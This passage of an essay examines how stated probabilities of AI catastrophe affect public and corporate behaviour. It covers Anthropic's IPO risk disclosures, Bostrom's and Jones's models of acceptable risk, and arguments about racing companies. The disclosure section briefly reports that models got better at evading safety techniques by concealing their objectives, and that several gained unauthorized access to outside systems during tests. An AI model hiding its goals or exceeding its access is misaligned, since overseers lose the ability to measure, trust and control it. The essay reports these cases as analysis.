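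Most of this research is also about sympathy for strangers. *The Risks We Dread* deals with threats to people's own communities and argues that fear of these works differently. Fear rises between a risk that would kill 10 people and one that would kill 100, then stays about the same for one that would kill 1,000. If it stayed at that level all the way to 8 billion deaths, extinction would frighten people hardly more than a large factory explosion. That would help explain how people can live calmly with a 10 percent risk of extinction. But they would have been just as insensitive to the number of deaths before anyone stated a probability, so stating one would not have caused their calm.

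The closest evidence on the effect of repeating a figure, as distinct from its size, comes from the pandemic. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* compares the wording of tweets with the daily figures for cases and deaths. As the figures rose, people used fewer emotional words, and the decline was similar in every country studied. Every kind of emotional wording except anxiety fell below its normal level. This is consistent with repetition dulling people's reactions, but time was also passing, and people may have run out of new things to say about being frightened. The calmer language also doesn't show that people had accepted the risk, since the same tweets showed a growing awareness of how deadly the situation was.

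### The reaction in September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 drew a stronger response than earlier ones, which suggests that repetition had not dulled the public to AI risk. Amodei's figures of 2023 and 2025 had drawn little attention outside the AI world, even though the latest of them was higher than Hubinger's. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views, and that Senator Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The investor David Sacks, who supports faster AI development and is close to President Trump, said that Anthropic's share offering "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

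A view count measures how often a post appeared on screens, not how many people it alarmed. Even so, the contrast with 2025 is too large to be consistent with a public that had grown numb. It also suggests that the size of a stated probability matters less than both sides of this debate assume, since the post with 110 million views contained no probability. Axios, however, thought the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it and added one.

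Several other things had changed since 2025. Coxon had given up his job, which made his sincerity easier to believe. He and Hubinger spoke of AI killing everyone within years, which was blunter than Amodei's wording. AI agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier, and Axios notes that Americans were already souring on AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. Any of these could explain the alarm, so nobody can conclude that the number caused it either.

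Some people did tire of the warnings. When Reuters reported on September 29 that Anthropic would warn investors of risks to humanity, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) began his comment with "Yawn". He was "so burned out on the extreme rhetoric" and increasingly thought that the risk to humanity was 0 percent. This is only one anecdote, but it is useful because Reece had stopped believing the warning rather than come to accept the danger. He still wanted companies to be careful. A poll that asked only how worried he was could not distinguish disbelief from acceptance.

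An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the same warning with no figure, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, or a 25 percent chance, and would repeat it over several weeks. Each time they would ask whether people believed the warning, how much it worried them, and whether companies should carry on. If numbers normalize catastrophe, people who still believed the figure would object less and less to building AI, and objections would fall less in the group that saw no figure.

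For now, some of the people citing the warnings in political arguments want AI development to stop. Sanders supported a ban on superintelligence by writing that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". If a number makes it easier for a company to proceed, it should not be this useful to the company's opponents.

### Getting used to the risk inside the companies

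The public has heard these probabilities occasionally, while AI researchers have discussed them for years, so habituation is more likely among researchers, as it was at Cohn's centre. Yet accounts from inside the companies describe people growing more afraid. Axios reporters who had talked with dozens of insiders over several months found them "increasingly spooked", which fits Marks's remark about senior staff. One explanation is that these employees keep finding new reasons to worry in models the public has not seen, whereas Cohn learned a new language during her year at the centre but nothing that made war look more likely.

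However, people can fear a technology and still develop it as a matter of routine. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. The company told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It had also said that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. That share is hard to judge, since some safety research needs little computing power. The release schedule is stronger evidence. A company that keeps releasing products at the normal pace while its staff discuss human extinction is treating the risk as an ordinary part of the work, which is normalization in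 the wide sense.

New models bring in customers, as Anthropic says in the filing. It would have had the same reason to release them even if nobody there had ever estimated the probability of extinction, so we can't infer from the releases that the probabilities helped.

OpenAI's staff, however, were evidently not too numb to stop a release. By late September the company had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1, over safety concerns, which even Reece welcomed as a good sign. But those concerns were about one model and followed internal safety tests. A company can act more directly on a bad test result than on a general estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because the result identifies which product to hold back.

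### How Anthropic describes catastrophe to investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission that lists the risks to investors. Listing them also helps protect the company from lawsuits. In September 2026, Fortune predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to disclose risks there, perhaps including existential ones. Anthropic's prospectus became public on October 26 and is a good place to check whether the warning of catastrophe has become routine text.

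ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence in full. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes these concerns to people "both within our organization" and outside it, including researchers and regulators. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run the systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. According to the filing, the risk is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponize the systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

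The sentence contains no probability or deadline, and "catastrophic or existential" could cover anything from a terrible accident to extinction. Hubinger had been specific about all three a few weeks earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the filing closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

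Other passages are more direct, and are not the kind that lawyers copy from one prospectus to the next. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

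But the form presents every danger as a danger to the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage about models improving faster than the company can make them safe. The consequences listed are "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which could hurt the business. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, counts 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" and cites a warning that a flaw in one Claude model could spread undetected to its successors. The harm described there is that Anthropic might become less able to deploy useful models. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This focus largely follows from the law, but readers who see extinction listed alongside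 staff turnover may well take extinction less seriously.

The length of Anthropic's risk factors suggests that the warning was not yet routine. They run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in the next longest in Mills's comparison. They fill 93 of 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, which owns xAI, fill 38 of more than 250. Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes, so the warning was still a novelty in October 2026. It could become standard quickly. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* presents it as a model for the companies that follow, and the phrase about risks to humanity had already survived unchanged from the draft Reuters saw in September to the version investors had in November. If OpenAI's prospectus contains nearly the same sentence, with the same conditions and still no probability,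 that will be much better evidence that the warning has become routine.

Investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion worth, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. This is weaker evidence of numbness than it seems, because someone who believes in a 10 percent chance of extinction can expect to profit in the other 90 percent of cases, and would be no safer buying government bonds. At least one reader, Senator Elizabeth Warren, had taken the warning as a reason for delay. She wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they became bound up with the public markets.

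### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics also make nearly the opposite charge, that the companies want people to be frightened. As Axios summarizes the argument, talk of extinction raises the companies' valuations by making their products sound powerful, and it invites regulation that would protect the largest firms from competitors. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of exploiting fear for political advantage. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Many people took the post for "fear marketing", while others called it a communications disaster.

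Coxon anticipated this and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". His word alone would not settle it, but the timing and results of the warnings support him. Legg gave his range for extinction in 2011, when DeepMind had no product to advertise. The September posts led a prominent investor to demand that the offering stop, whereas marketing would have aimed to attract investors. If Anthropic were using fear to sell shares, its most frightening statements should have been in the prospectus, but Mowshowitz found that the company was most restrained there. Legal caution may explain some of that restraint, since a company can be held liable for what it tells investors.

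The physicist Max Tegmark makes a narrower accusation that is harder to dismiss. He says that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about self-improving AI while telling prospective investors that their progress towards it is a "competitive advantage". Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports part of this. He thinks self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. The accusation can be correct even if the warning is sincere, because the ability to self-improve would make the models both more dangerous and more valuable.

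A sincere warning can also help to sell a company. Ortutay observes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. In their letter to investors, the founders say they started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". A high probability of catastrophe gives a business with that purpose a reason to exist. An employee who believes that careful people should be the ones building AI has more reason to work there if they think the risk is 25 percent than if they think it is 1 percent. The number would then make proceeding easier because it is alarming, and it would lose that effect if people got used to it.

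## Weighing the risk against the promised benefits

Someone can believe in a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and still think it right to go ahead, if the benefits in the other 75 percent of cases are large enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how large they would have to be. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for urging the world to take human extinction more seriously, points out that about 170,000 people already die every day and that most people alive now will be dead within a few decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a deadly illness, although a surgeon would first ask for the patient's consent.

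His simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching adds to life expectancy when

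(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The general formula is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life stays the same, the cut-off is one minus the ratio of the old life expectancy to the new one.

The result doesn't depend on anyone living for a thousand years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. A 25 percent risk would still pass, because people could expect 0.75 × 60, or 45, more years of life, five more than they can now. A 25 percent risk would fail only if the gain fell to about 13 years, and a 10 percent risk only if it fell to about four and a half. Amodei's figures also include disasters that many people would survive, so they imply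 a lower chance of everyone dying, which passes more easily.

### How far the cut-off moves

The simple model gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in more elaborate models of when to launch, and the same adjustments greatly change the simple model's results. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom remarks that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, though it is an even bet under the simple model.

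The table applies each change separately. The third row uses a standard curve for declining value, with a curvature Bostrom takes from health economics research. The last row shows the result if ordinary medicine would have added ten years anyway.

| Assumption | Cut-off if people would live another 1,400 years | Cut-off if they would live another 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97 percent | 33 percent |
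| People discount the future by 3 percent a year | 44 percent | 15 percent |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 93 percent | 26 percent |
| Ordinary medicine would add 10 years anyway | 96 percent | 17 percent |

With the longer lifespan, a 25 percent risk is below the cut-off in every row. With the shorter one, it is above the cut-off in two rows and barely below it in a third. Better lives would also raise the cut-offs, and if life after the launch were twice as good, the 15 percent cut-off would become 58 percent. So the case for accepting Amodei's 25 percent depends heavily on what superintelligence would do for medicine, which nobody knows any better than the risk. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

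Individuals also differ widely from the averages. Someone with 10 years left who would gain 20 more should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, while a child with 70 years left should accept at most 22 percent for the same gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable.

### Growth against extinction

The other great promise of AI is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk that wealth could justify, and found that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

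Jones measures what people would lose in terms of what they consume. American agencies' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. Since 6 is less than 10, people should start using the AI. But as they get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

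How long that takes depends on a number that economists call γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The left-hand side then rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and people must become about 55 times richer before it goes from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is

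1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33 percent

If γ is 2, the left-hand side is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, so people should stop once they are 57 percent richer. That would take about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If γ is 3, they should accept a total risk of only about 2 percent.

The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. This makes the calculation hard to rely on, since forecasters' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of two.

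Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. The whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Jones also considers an AI that gives everyone infinite consumption, and one that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Value of extra consumption | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
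|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ just above 1) | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7 percent, because wellbeing has a ceiling and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of the remaining seventh anyway, once people discount the future, which leaves a fourteenth, or 7.1 percent. Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing, because they imply that people should risk almost certain extinction for infinite consumption.

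Wealth alone, then, can't justify even the low end of Amodei's range unless extra consumption loses value slowly. Longer lives can, because they are "in the same units" as the risk, as Jones puts it, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Even so, when γ is 3, longer lives only just justify a 25 percent risk, and only if AI doubles human life expectancy.

Jones also notes that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people. If γ is 2, a person who consumes ten times the American average values a year of life at 69 years of their own consumption, and should reject AI that brings 10 percent growth if the yearly risk is above about 0.14 percent. The people who run AI companies are far richer than that, so by this model they should be among the most cautious people. If they are not, they may care less about money than the model assumes, have a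 γ closer to 1, or expect a large share of the gains.

A risk that passes a cut-off should also still be reduced if people can do so cheaply. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and considers what it would be worth paying to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of his scenarios, the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its output, or nearly $300 billion, every year on reducing the risk, even counting only people alive today. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and the spending achieves little. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about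 0.3 percent.

### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that a person's "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", a figure he reached by considering what he wanted, without any model.

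Some readers mistook the 2 percent for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. The next month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was the highest risk he would accept, and also gave an estimate. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". His estimate of the risk was already at the top of what he would accept. If he had been using that figure as a limit, a small increase in his estimate should have changed his mind.

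By September 2026, Aaronson was much more worried. He wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he himself had been wrong, but he didn't give a new percentage. AI had by then answered some of the questions he had hoped it would, including a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People have no reason to accept more risk for answers they already have, so the remaining questions would have to justify any future 2 percent risk.

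Aaronson's 2 percent covered the whole bargain. Häggström warns against applying it to one product at a time. If 2 percent is acceptable for one model, a company can say the same of the next one, and so can its competitors. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493

To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. The 1957 study of accidental nuclear explosions similarly divided a national limit among all the weapons in the stockpile. Risk also adds up over repeated launches under Bostrom's cut-off. Two launches with a 25 percent risk each have a combined risk of 44 percent, which is above the cut-off if superintelligence adds only 20 years.

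The calculation treats every release as equally dangerous, but real releases would vary. A minor update might add almost nothing to the risk, and a safe year with one model is some evidence that a similar one is safe, though NASA was far too reassured by such evidence. Still, Häggström is right that an acceptable probability means little until someone says how many times a company may take that risk.

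The benefits also need to be divided among releases. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. He grants that a new AI model does far more good than saving five minutes. But a company deciding whether to release its next model can count 1,400 years of life as the benefit only if that model brings the cures. The benefit of most releases lies somewhere between that of the taxi ride and that of the surgery, and is probably closer to that of the taxi ride.

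### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom's calculation takes the person-affecting view, whereas much of his earlier work treated the loss of future generations as the main reason to prevent extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the person-affecting restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and disown the conclusion if anyone objects.

Future people are easy to add to the model. Let *F* be the value of all future generations, in years of life for each person alive today. If the launch kills everyone, *F* is lost as well. When superintelligence adds 20 years, launching is worthwhile if

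(1 − *x*) × (60 + *F*) > 40 + *F*, which gives *x* < 20 ÷ (60 + *F*)

If all future generations together matter only as much as the remaining lives of the present generation, *F* is 40 and the cut-off falls from 33 to 20 percent, below Amodei's 25 percent. With 1,400-year lives, the same change lowers the cut-off only from 97 to 94 percent.

Someone who counts future people equally would accept a much lower risk. Bostrom earlier estimated that the Earth could support another 10 million billion people, or about 1.2 million for each person alive now, a figure Häggström calls conservative. If each of them lived 73 years, *F* would be about 89 million, and even 1,400-year lives for the present generation would justify a risk of only about 15 in a million. That is five times the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Arthur Compton, but less than a ten-thousandth of 25 percent.

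This version assumes that humanity is safe without AI. If humanity faces a chance *b* of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would remove it, then anyone who cares mainly about the future should launch when *x* is below *b*. Aaronson thought in 2023 that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was far above 2 percent even without AI. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of building superintelligence against the danger of waiting, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Justifying a 25 percent risk this way requires believing that humanity has at least a 25 percent chance of destroying itself without superintelligence, and that superintelligence would save it.

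Jones found that counting future generations can even raise the acceptable risk. If people hardly discount the future and AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at today's level forever. If ordinary medicine could halve it in 200 years, AI would help only the generations before then, and most of the case for accepting such a high risk would disappear.

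In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he was not claiming that the person-affecting view was correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He wanted to work out its implications because it might be part of a better view. He also argued that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and expect nuclear waste to stay sealed for centuries. Both are right, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. With a 20-year gain, even the weak concern in the example above reverses the answer for a 25 percent risk.

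### Counting years instead of preferences

The model also values a life by its length and quality, regardless of what the person wants. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Some people dislike the idea of living for a thousand years, in some cases for religious reasons. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can support either side, since people who want more time for their grandchildren may also want a cure for their parents. That may be true of relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

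Häggström thinks that an average person, offered a life of a thousand years for a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030, would find the offer absurd. He has no survey to support this, and people often answer strange hypothetical questions badly. But he gets some support from a study that Bostrom cites as evidence that old people value staying alive. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. This suggests that people are reluctant to trade the life they have for a better one, even when they are ill and the trade carries no risk.

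The simple model has only two outcomes, long life and sudden death, and one reader objected that there could be worse ones. A small group might control a superintelligence and use it to keep everyone else in servitude. Suppose that superintelligence adds 20 years if all goes well, and that the chances are 25 percent for universal death, 5 percent for 40 years of misery, and 70 percent for success. If the misery is as bad as ordinary life is good, the expected value is

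0.70 × 60 − 0.05 × 40 = 40 years

This is exactly what people have without the launch, so a 5 percent chance of that kind of misery would cancel the whole expected gain.

### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when someone launches superintelligence. One reader pointed out that the model therefore gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years of life each. Almost everyone would call the second plan an atrocity.

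The objection is just as strong at the probabilities AI leaders state. With a 20-year gain and a 25 percent risk, the equivalent plan kills about two billion people so that the other six billion can live 60 more years instead of 40. Under the model, this plan is an improvement because it increases total life-years.

The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than the massacre, because the survivors of a massacre could have children and rebuild, whereas losing the gamble would leave no survivors. The reader concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the massacre, and that anyone who finds the massacre unacceptable should reject the gamble too.

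Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below about 97 percent. It was never meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable". He added further models because this one leaves out so much, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. And some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

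The first part of the reply is fair, and anyone who presents the 97 percent as Bostrom's view of what the world should accept is misquoting him. But launching at high risk is also optimal in some of the more elaborate models. The reader calculated that in one of them, where the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32 percent. The reply also distinguishes killing people from letting technology advance, but a company that builds a system it thinks may kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

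The inference from the massacre to the gamble is weaker. A massacre sacrifices some people for others, whereas in the gamble everyone wins or loses together, which some people will think is fairer. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and says this could justify lower cut-offs than his.

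### What nuclear forces offered in return

Nuclear planners could not have used Jones's argument about growth, because the benefit of their forces was to prevent a loss. The missiles would have had almost no value without the Soviet threat, while a cure for cancer would be worth having even without rivals. Aaronson lists possible civilian uses for nuclear explosives, such as powering spacecraft, deflecting asteroids and redirecting rivers. None came about, mostly because governments decided in the 1960s, in his words, "not to normalize their use".

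He draws the opposite lesson from nuclear power. Anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were protecting the world, but in his view they made it burn more fossil fuel and brought on today's climate crisis. Even if he blames them too much, refusing a dangerous technology can also harm people, who may never know that the refusal was the cause.

This difference weakens the comparison between AI executives and nuclear planners. A company that proceeds despite a 25 percent risk may be making a terrible bet, but it may be doing so because it expects to cure most diseases, not necessarily because it has grown used to the idea of catastrophe. The expected benefits also allow people to use a stated probability to justify proceeding. They could not use the damage criterion in the same way, because it contained no probability. A probability of catastrophe can be entered directly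 into Bostrom's inequality, and 25 percent is often low enough to favor going ahead.

Bostrom makes the two cases look more alike by presenting superintelligence as a defence against death. But deterrence, if it worked, prevented the same kind of disaster that it risked. Ageing kills individuals, while their children and societies survive. Treating ageing as equal to extinction requires the person-affecting view.

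An argument that could justify a decision may have played no part in it. Bostrom and Jones do not run AI companies, and Häggström fears that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and find encouragement there, not that he already relies on it. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones says that developers and investors such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledge that AI is a "double-edged sword", but this does not show that they have weighed its risks against its benefits. In 2023 Aaronson weighed a 2 percent chance of AI destroying humanity against a similar or better chance of AI saving it and concluded that research should continue, but he was a researcher at OpenAI and did not run the company.

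Amodei has supplied some of the inputs for a calculation. He has given probabilities for the good and bad outcomes, and in a 2024 essay he described a century of scientific progress happening in a decade. In the interviews where he gave his figures, he did not combine these or say how much risk the benefits would justify. When the risk was compared to that of a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing, he called it too high, though he could have replied, as Bostrom would, that the passengers are already dying.

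## Working out how much risk one company adds

Amodei's defence of Anthropic also applies to the plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. If the plane will take off whoever flies it, a careful pilot helps the passengers by taking over from a careless one, and can still think that 25 percent is far too high. Similarly, a chief executive who believes that rivals would build AI anyway compares the 25 percent with the risk if the company stayed out, and the difference between the two is the marginal risk.

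### How the leaders put the argument

*Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports that both men agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing to build superintelligence to prevent that. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he never expected anyone to agree to it, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). By July he had his own AI company. Someone who expects every rival to refuse a pause has little to gain by pausing alone, and may decide to join the race and try to influence it.

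In January 2026, Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If he is right, a company that stays out affects who builds AI but not whether anyone does.

In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how he came to work on AI. He thought the probability of disaster depended on the builders' choices, and disagreed with people who pictured building AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability. He therefore asked "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", and he adds that how it is built matters enormously when many others are able to build it.

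Critics complain that stated probabilities of catastrophe shift the debate from whether to proceed to how. Amodei makes this shift in his essay without using a probability. He argues instead that others are also building AI and that the probability of catastrophe isn't fixed.

Anthropic also hopes to change what its rivals do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which the company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes others to copy it. His example, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If this works, Anthropic makes its competitors' systems safer as well as its own.

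### A made-up example

The numbers here are invented, and catastrophe means human extinction. Suppose the total risk is 27 percent if a careful company stays out of AI development. If it takes part, the risk falls to 25 percent because rivals copy its safety methods and it wins customers from less careful firms.

marginal risk = risk with the company − risk without it = 25 − 27 = −2 percentage points

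On these figures, the company lowers the risk by joining. A leader who believes them can therefore say publicly that the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, call that intolerable, and keep running the company without contradiction.

Now suppose that rivals respond to the new competitor by moving faster and testing less, and that this adds 4 points. The total with the company is then 29 percent:

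marginal risk = 29 − 27 = +2 percentage points

Joining now raises the overall risk, although the company is just as careful as before. Joining would leave the risk unchanged if the extra speed added exactly 2 points.

We can't tell from a stated probability which case we are in. It gives the risk with the company, but to do the subtraction we would also have to know the risk in a world without the company, which nobody can observe. Amodei said in June that Anthropic lowers the probability more than it raises it. That is a claim about the result of this subtraction, and he has a large financial interest in the answer.

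The marginal risk in the example is also small compared with the uncertainty about the total, since Amodei's range is 15 percentage points wide. Still, people can sometimes tell that a change helps without knowing the total, as Gowers did with his institute for mathematical work on AI safety. But he had little reason to fear that others would respond to the institute by making AI more dangerous.

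### Several companies making the same argument

Suppose one reckless company would create a risk of 15 percent by itself, and five careful companies then join the race one after another. Each removes 2 points through its precautions and adds 4 by speeding everyone up. The total rises by 2 points each time:

15 + 5 × (4 − 2) = 25 percent

Each of the five companies can truthfully say that its precautions removed 2 points of risk. Those claims add up to 10 points removed, even though the risk has risen by 10 points.

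These companies are mistaken because they leave out the effect of the extra speed. But companies can also create a large risk together without any of them making a mistake. Suppose five companies are building AI and the total risk is 25 percent. If any one of them left, careless firms would take its customers and the risk would rise to 27 percent. If all of them stopped and nobody replaced them, it would fall to 1 percent. Each company's marginal risk is −2 points, so each is right to stay as long as the others do. Together, though, they are responsible for 24 points of risk.

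Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do. That would be true of the five companies in the example if, besides caring about the risk, they wanted something they would lose by stopping, such as profit or the glory of being first. But if they cared only about the risk, there would be no such dilemma, because each would gladly stop once it could trust the others to stop too. How a company responds to the prospect of a joint halt is therefore good evidence of why it is building AI.

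### Critics of the argument

Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse. But he objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so leads others to do the same. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. In the made-up example, such a company might keep most of the 2-point benefit while adding much less than 4 points to the risk.

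In September 2026 Anthropic was winning the AI race, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and it was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive, Amodei, called for the race to slow down. Amodei replies that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Those sacrifices probably reduced the pressure on rivals, but Anthropic remained ahead.

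Häggström's warning about a 2 percent risk also applies here. If one company may take that risk, its competitors can claim the same right. The taxi driver in his example, who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, could also use the argument from rivals and say that a worse driver would otherwise pick up the same passengers and jump the same bridge. That would be a decent excuse if it were true, but the passengers might ask how he knew and whether he had tried talking to the other driver.

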